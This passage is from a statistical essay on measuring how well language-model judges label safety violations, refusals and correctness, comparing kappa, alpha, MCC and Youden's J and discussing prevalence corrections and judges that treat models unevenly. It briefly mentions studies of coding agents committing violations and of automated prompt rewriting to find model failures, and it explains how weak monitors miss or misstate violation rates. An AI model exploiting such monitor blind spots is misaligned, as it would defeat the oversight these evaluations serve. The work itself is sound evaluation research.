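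This assumes that the program keeps guessing in the old proportions. Once its developers knew the new prevalence, they could retrain it or make it flag less readily. That would probably change J too, so a test result for the old version would no longer apply, whichever measure they used.

### Ten positives in 1,000 items

J does not depend on prevalence, but the precision of its estimate depends on how many positives the test set contains. A random sample of 1,000 items at a prevalence of 1% has about ten positives. Suppose the classifier catches nine of ten and raises 50 false alarms among the 990 negatives. The next table shows what happens if it misses one more positive.

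| Measure | Nine of ten caught | Eight of ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.14 |

One more missed positive among the 1,000 items lowers every measure by about a tenth of its value, whereas one more false alarm would lower J by only 0.001. When a classifier finds nine of ten positives, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%, so the true J could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Finding 90 of 100 narrows the interval to between 82% and 95%, but at 1% prevalence a random sample would need 10,000 items to include 100 positives, and at 0.1% it would need 100,000. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that in tasks with several classes, balanced accuracy can be volatile when a rare class has few or unreliable labels.

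Carpentier and colleagues measured the same effect for their version of kappa, which equals F1. In simulations with a true value of 0.7, the 95% interval was 0.35 wide on average when at least one rater had marked 20 items, and 0.12 wide when at least one had marked 200. The number of items that both raters left unmarked made no difference. Vanbelle and colleagues add that common statistical programs often calculate kappa's standard error as if the true kappa were 0, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

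Small counts probably explain some of the strangest published kappas. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether language models can spot violations by coding agents, which are programs that write and run software on their own. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two very rare kinds. The paper attributes the negative values to kappa's behavior when one class dominates. That explains why they are close to 0 but not why they are negative, because rarity can't pull kappa below 0. When kappa is negative, J is too, so the model flagged the annotators' violations less often than it flagged the other items, most likely because it caught none. But if there were only three violations, a model that catches half of all violations would miss all three one time in eight, so neither −0.02 nor the J from the same table would be good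 evidence that the model cannot do the task.

Mistakes in the reference labels distort a classifier's measured accuracy more when positives are rare. Foody points out that measured sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence if the reference is imperfect. Suppose the person who labeled the 10,000 items wrongly marked 1% of the negatives as positive. The reference would then contain 199 positives, 99 of them actually negative. The classifier would flag 90 of the 100 real positives and, if its errors were unrelated to the labeler's, about 5 of the 99 mislabeled negatives. Its apparent sensitivity would be 95/199, or 48%, and its apparent J would be 0.43 instead of 0.85. With equal classes, the same rate of mislabeling would lower J only to 0.84. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore have a second person check the items labeled positive before paying for more negatives.

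## Choosing a language model as a judge, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build language models need to know how often a model breaks a safety rule, refuses a harmless request or gets an answer right. They give the model a fixed set of prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each answer. The share of answers the judge flags is the model's reported rate, and a company may compare these rates to decide which version to release. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, credits two projects from 2023, MT-Bench and G-Eval, with helping to establish the use of language models as judges.

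To choose a judge, researchers have people label a sample of answers, often called a golden set, and compare each candidate model's labels with the human labels. This produces a confusion matrix in which the human labels are treated as the truth. Many researchers then reduce the matrix to a kappa.

### Kappas reported for judges

Four papers from 2026 show the usual pattern. *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a test of models that consult documents before answering, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether each answer matched an expected unsafe one, and two people checked 100 of its labels. For *EUDAIMONIA*, six people labeled whether each of 90 answers violated a given rule. For *BLUEX v2*, two reviewers graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against 200 yes-or-no criteria. *Regime-Conditional Verification* compared the safety labels of OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano with the human labels in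 two existing datasets.

| Comparison of judge and people | Items | Agreement | Kappa | Items in the smaller class (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | 100 | 95–96% | 0.90–0.92 | 50% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 86.7% | 0.71 | 36% |
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 | 87.0–89.5% | 0.64–0.69 | 22–24% |
| *Regime-Conditional Verification*, first dataset | 16,422 | 91.9% | 0.84 | 50% |
| *Regime-Conditional Verification*, second dataset | 11,708 | 93.0% | 0.77 | 18% |

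The last column, expected agreement, is calculated from the two before it as (A_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa). If the judge and the people use the labels at similar rates, it measures how uneven the classes are.

GPT-5-Nano agreed with people slightly more often on the second dataset than on the first, but its kappa was lower. With equal classes, 93.0% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reported the highest kappas in the table, and it drew its 100 items from both the true and the false conditions, so its sample was balanced by design. Ranking these judges by kappa would therefore partly reflect how balanced their samples were.

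*MUSE* (2026) shows how sampling can change a single judge's kappa. On a stratified sample of 140 answers, the judge's kappa with people was 0.61 for whether an answer fully complied with a request. When the researchers reweighted the sample to match how often each of the judge's labels occurred, kappa was 0.67 and accuracy was 98%. These two figures imply that only about 3% of answers fully complied. Kappa rose even though full compliance was rare, presumably because the most common answers were also the easiest to judge.

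Pooling different questions can also raise kappa. The judges in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the paper on chatbots and psychosis, each made 448 judgments by applying seven yes-or-no criteria to 64 answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before settling their differences. If answers almost always meet one criterion and almost never meet another, a judge can raise its pooled kappa just by answering yes to the first and no to the second. The paper also reports the results for each criterion, which guards against this.

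A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the human raters will agree with them more than they agree with each other. With balanced classes and independent errors, the kappa of two raters is roughly the product of their J values. Two people who each have a J of 0.8 will have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, and a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.80 with either of them. *BLUEX v2* nevertheless treats the kappa between its two reviewers, 0.82, as a practical ceiling for the judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) assumes the same about its own raters, reasoning that a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.

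This may have happened in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), in which three language models and three experts labeled 4,052 items with balanced classes. The average kappa was 0.62 between experts and 0.69 between models and experts. If the errors were independent, the experts had a J of about 0.79 and the models about 0.88. The models might instead have shared some of the experts' mistakes, and the kappas are consistent with both explanations. James also cites a warning against treating human agreement as a hard limit for machines.

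Some researchers check a judge only against another judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.627 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 100 text completions for how well they fitted human values. The researchers had picked similar numbers of completions with low, middling and high scores, which tends to raise alpha, so a random sample might have given a lower value. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer grading instructions raised the alpha among five judges without bringing their grades closer to people's.

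*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares models with a human gold standard using alpha, and grades them by Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.67. Krippendorff meant these cut-offs for raters of equal standing. A model with an alpha of 0.70 could be missing a rare category or overusing it.

### When almost every answer fails

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes a program that searches for a model's weaknesses. The program rewrites a prompt, for example by adding a misleading condition, and gives it to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three larger models then judge whether the answer fails, and a fourth decides when they disagree. The program tries up to five rewrites of each prompt, and every prompt in the study eventually produced a confirmed failure.

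Each pair of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the answers, but their kappas were between −0.11 and −0.05. Khandelwal attributes this to the first of Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradoxes, since 90% to 97% of each judge's verdicts were "fail". The paper describes 45 prompts, but these figures fit the 30 prompts of its pilot. One judge passed one answer and the other two passed three each. The latter two agreed on 24 of 30 answers, or 80%. If each had chosen 27 answers to fail at random, they would have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11.

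The counts also show that no answer received a "pass" from two judges. Two judges who each pass three of 30 answers must agree on at least 24, so this pair had the lowest agreement possible, and a negative kappa correctly reflects that. Gwet's AC1 would be 0.76 for the same pair.

Khandelwal recommends reporting how often the panel split on each type of task. The judges never split on reasoning problems, but they split on five instruction-following prompts. Split rates help find the hard cases, but they don't show which judge was right. J can't show this either, because the program kept rewriting each prompt until it found a failure. If the confirmed verdicts are correct, all the answers are positives, and the judges' sensitivities are 97%, 90% and 90%. J also requires specificity, which can't be calculated without some answers known to be good.

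Other researchers have dropped kappa when their labels were skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses AC1 as its main coefficient. PABAK and AC1 can both be high for raters who never look at the items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses alpha but explains its limits. In four of the studies it examines, fewer than 14% of the labels are positive, and alpha is below 0.45 although people agree more than 85% of the time. According to the paper, changing a single label in a set of 100 texts can also move alpha sharply.

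### How a judge changes the rate it measures

Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, start from what a company does with the judge's labels, which is to compare models by how often they misbehave. A judge flags some real violations and some harmless answers, so

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

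measured rate = false positive rate + J × true rate

If the judge makes errors at the same rates for two models, the false positive rate cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = J × true difference

So J is the factor by which a judge shrinks a real difference in rates. The judge with 63 true positives and 133 false positives in 1,000 items has a false positive rate of 14.5% and a J of 0.61. If one model breaks the rules in 5% of its answers and another in 10%, this judge will flag about 17.6% and 20.6% of their answers. The measured gap is three percentage points instead of five, and both rates are far too high.

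Collot and colleagues support their argument with two comparisons of real judges, each on 1,000 items. This judge is judge A in the first comparison. Collot and colleagues published the counts but did not calculate the chance-corrected coefficients, which the table adds. Krippendorff's alpha equals Scott's pi to two decimal places.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
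|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20% | 20% |
| True / false positives | 63 / 133 | 47 / 69 | 50 / 20 | 40 / 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| J | **0.61** | 0.49 | **0.225** | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | **0.90** | 0.83 | **0.84** |
| F1 | 0.45 | **0.47** | **0.37** | 0.33 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | **0.42** | **0.30** | 0.29 |
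| Pi | 0.36 | **0.41** | **0.27** | 0.24 |
| MCC | **0.43** | 0.42 | 0.35 | **0.41** |

Collot and colleagues consider judge A the right choice in both cases. In case 1, however, kappa, pi and alpha are all higher for judge B, as are accuracy and F1. Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. At this prevalence, J counts a miss as heavily as 11 false alarms, so it is higher for judge A, whereas kappa puts much less weight on a miss. In case 2, both kappa and J are higher for judge A, though kappa is only slightly higher.

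### The simulation and what it leaves out

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, since two cases are little evidence. In each, they drew three judges with random error rates and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one whose measured violation rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then calculated each measure on a separate golden set and tested how often it would have led to choosing that judge, and how much less accurately the models were ordered when it didn't.

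| Measure | Picks the best judge | Average loss, in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Five models make ten pairs, so choosing by F1 lost almost one pair on average, and choosing by balanced accuracy lost about a third of one. Choosing by balanced accuracy also lost the least when violations were rare in the golden set. The main text gives 200 answers per model labeled by each judge and 800 items in the golden set, while the appendix gives 2,000 for both.

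The simulation does not include kappa, pi or alpha, although Collot and colleagues argue against all three. Kappa would probably have done better than accuracy and F1, which sometimes score a judge that is worse than guessing higher than one that is better than guessing. Kappa never does this, because it always has the same sign as J. It is harder to guess how kappa would compare with balanced accuracy. The simulated judges are also unusual. Their sensitivity and false positive rate were each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so half of them are worse than guessing. A company is more likely to choose among several decent judges that differ in how readily they flag an answer.

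For such judges, J does not account for sampling noise. If a judge flags a share q of a model's answers, the measured rate varies from sample to sample in proportion to √[q(1 − q)]. Frequent false alarms raise q and so increase this noise. The next table shows roughly how many answers from each model the two judges in case 1 would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

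| True rates of the two models | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 54,000 | 49,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 20% and 30% | 870 | 1,030 |

When violations are rare, judge A's larger J is offset by its extra false alarms. In case 2, judge B is clearly better by this test. It needs about 1,500 answers from each model to tell a true rate of 15% from one of 25%, while judge A needs about 2,000. Dividing J by the noise ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does at the same prevalence, which is why judge B has the higher MCC in case 2 and the two judges have almost the same MCC in case 1.

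This weakens the claim that J identifies the best judge, but judge labels are cheap enough that a company can often buy more. Once it has enough, sampling noise no longer matters, and the main danger is that the judge treats one model's answers differently from another's. A larger J then helps because it shrinks the real difference between the models less, so the judge's uneven treatment is less likely to hide it.

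A different purpose can also call for a different measure. Precision matters if people review every flagged answer or a program deletes it. In case 1, if 1% of answers were violations, about 5% of judge A's flags and 7% of judge B's would be correct. Collot and colleagues accept that safety teams may care most about recall or another single property, and recommend looking at the whole confusion matrix.

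Golden labels come from people, who disagree. In *MUSE*, the kappa between two people on full compliance was only 0.56. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the people's, the J measured on a golden set is the true J multiplied by the markedness of the golden labels, which measures how well the labels predict the truth. This markedness is the same for every judge on the same golden set, so errors in the labels make all the judges look worse without changing their order. But a judge that tends to repeat the people's mistakes will look better than it is.

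### Recovering the true rate

The equation for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. It changes Judge A's measured positive rate of 20.6% to (0.206 − 0.145) / 0.614 = 10%. The correction requires both J and the false positive rate, and kappa provides neither. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges because it stays valid when positives are more common in the golden set than in the answers under test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

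Without a correction, the measured violation rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above it. The threshold is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which is 38% for judge A in case 1 and 15% for judge B. Most safety violations are rarer than either figure, so a company that published uncorrected rates would overstate them with both judges, and more with judge A.

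The corrected rate is often imprecise, because dividing by J also magnifies any error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. Suppose judge A labels an unlimited number of answers and the correction gives 10%. With 83 violations and 917 harmless answers in the golden set, the 95% interval still extends about 3.7 points on either side. If people instead labeled 1,000 randomly chosen answers from the new model, without using a judge, the interval would extend about 1.9 points on either side.

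Lee and colleagues compared the correction with using the same human labels directly. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity that grades a very large number of answers, the correction does better only if both figures exceed about 85%. At 90%, it does better for true rates between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 1%, both figures must be slightly above 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. However, a company that has measured a judge's error rates once can apply them to many models, while direct labeling must be repeated for each one.

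A rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found about a fifth of the problems in conversations with software agents and reported none in one batch. If a judge with that sensitivity flags nothing in 100 answers, the true rate could be as high as 15%, because at that rate it would miss every problem about one time in 20. A reader who sees the 0% can't work this out without knowing the judge's sensitivity.

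The error rates must also come from the right mix of items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) concerns the share of views going to content that breaks a platform's rules, so a mistake on a widely seen post counts for more. If popular posts are harder to judge, error rates from an ordinary sample will give the wrong correction.

### A judge that treats models differently

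Both the argument for J and the correction assume that the judge's error rates don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Researchers often don't test this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. The judge's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94, which gives a J of 0.84, and the paper used these figures to correct rates over 65,704 pairs. The test set had no pairs in which both comments came from people, and applying the figures to such pairs is, according to the paper, plausible but untested. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores matched the human consensus more closely for answers from Claude models than for answers from GPT models.

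Fiedler measured what happens when the assumption fails, using test questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The next table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in accuracy, in percentage points.

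| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, with human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected labels put the wrong model ahead. The correction more than doubled the error with Mistral Large and increased it by about 60% with Gemma 4 31B, because it divided a misleading difference by a small J. The 95% intervals for these estimates excluded zero, so a researcher would have been confident in the wrong result.

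PPI++ starts from the share of a model's answers that people marked correct in a small sample. It then takes the share the judge marked correct among all the answers, subtracts the share it marked correct in that sample, and adds the difference multiplied by a weight. If the judge is poor, the weight is close to 0 and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology, this estimate gave the right winner but greatly overstated its lead. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Rogan and Gladen's estimator needs a nonzero J, and Fiedler's results suggest that J should be well above zero in practice.

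Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and publishing J and its difference between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one does not make the comparison safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

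### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Many projects have no correct labels, only the opinions of several people, and their researchers want to know whether a language model could do a person's share of the work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that agreement coefficients don't answer this, because they describe agreement within a group instead of comparing the model with the group, and nobody has established which value would be good enough. Their test needs at least three annotators and often only 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

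1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is higher after an allowance for its lower cost, which is 10 points against crowd workers and 20 against experts.
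5. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt, but on two of the ten, no model passed with a plain prompt.

A useless judge can pass the basic version of the alternative annotator test when the class is rare. Suppose 5% of items are violations and three crowd workers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Compared with any one worker, a judge that never flags anything does worse on about 2.6% of items, better on 1.1% (when the worker raises a false alarm), and equally well on the rest. The 1.5-point difference is well within the 10-point allowance. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for imbalanced labels, which researchers should use for most safety violations.

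Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, base a newer test on Krippendorff's alpha. They calculate alpha from three human labels for each item, then replace one of the three with the model's label and calculate it again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items (a bootstrap), and the model passes if the results show with 95% confidence that the replacement increases disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than a tenth. The test does not use the annotators' identities, so it works when different people label different items.

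In the example above, alpha is 0.63 for the three workers and 0.30 when the judge that flags nothing replaces one of them. The allowed loss is 0.037, so the judge fails. Here the chance correction works as Scott intended, and comparing two alphas on the same items avoids the problem that alpha depends on prevalence. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on a set of images with known labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

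Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. All the models passed on opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

The test is of little use when people hardly agree with one another. If a random guesser replaces one of three people, only one of the three pairs of raters still consists of two people, so alpha falls by about two thirds. If the people's alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40, and the test allows a fall of only 0.04. If their alpha is 0.05, it falls by about 0.03, and the test allows almost 0.10, so the guesser can pass. In simulations, random models began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. On several of their datasets, in which people chose the better of two generated images, videos or voices, human alpha was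 between 0.01 and 0.12.
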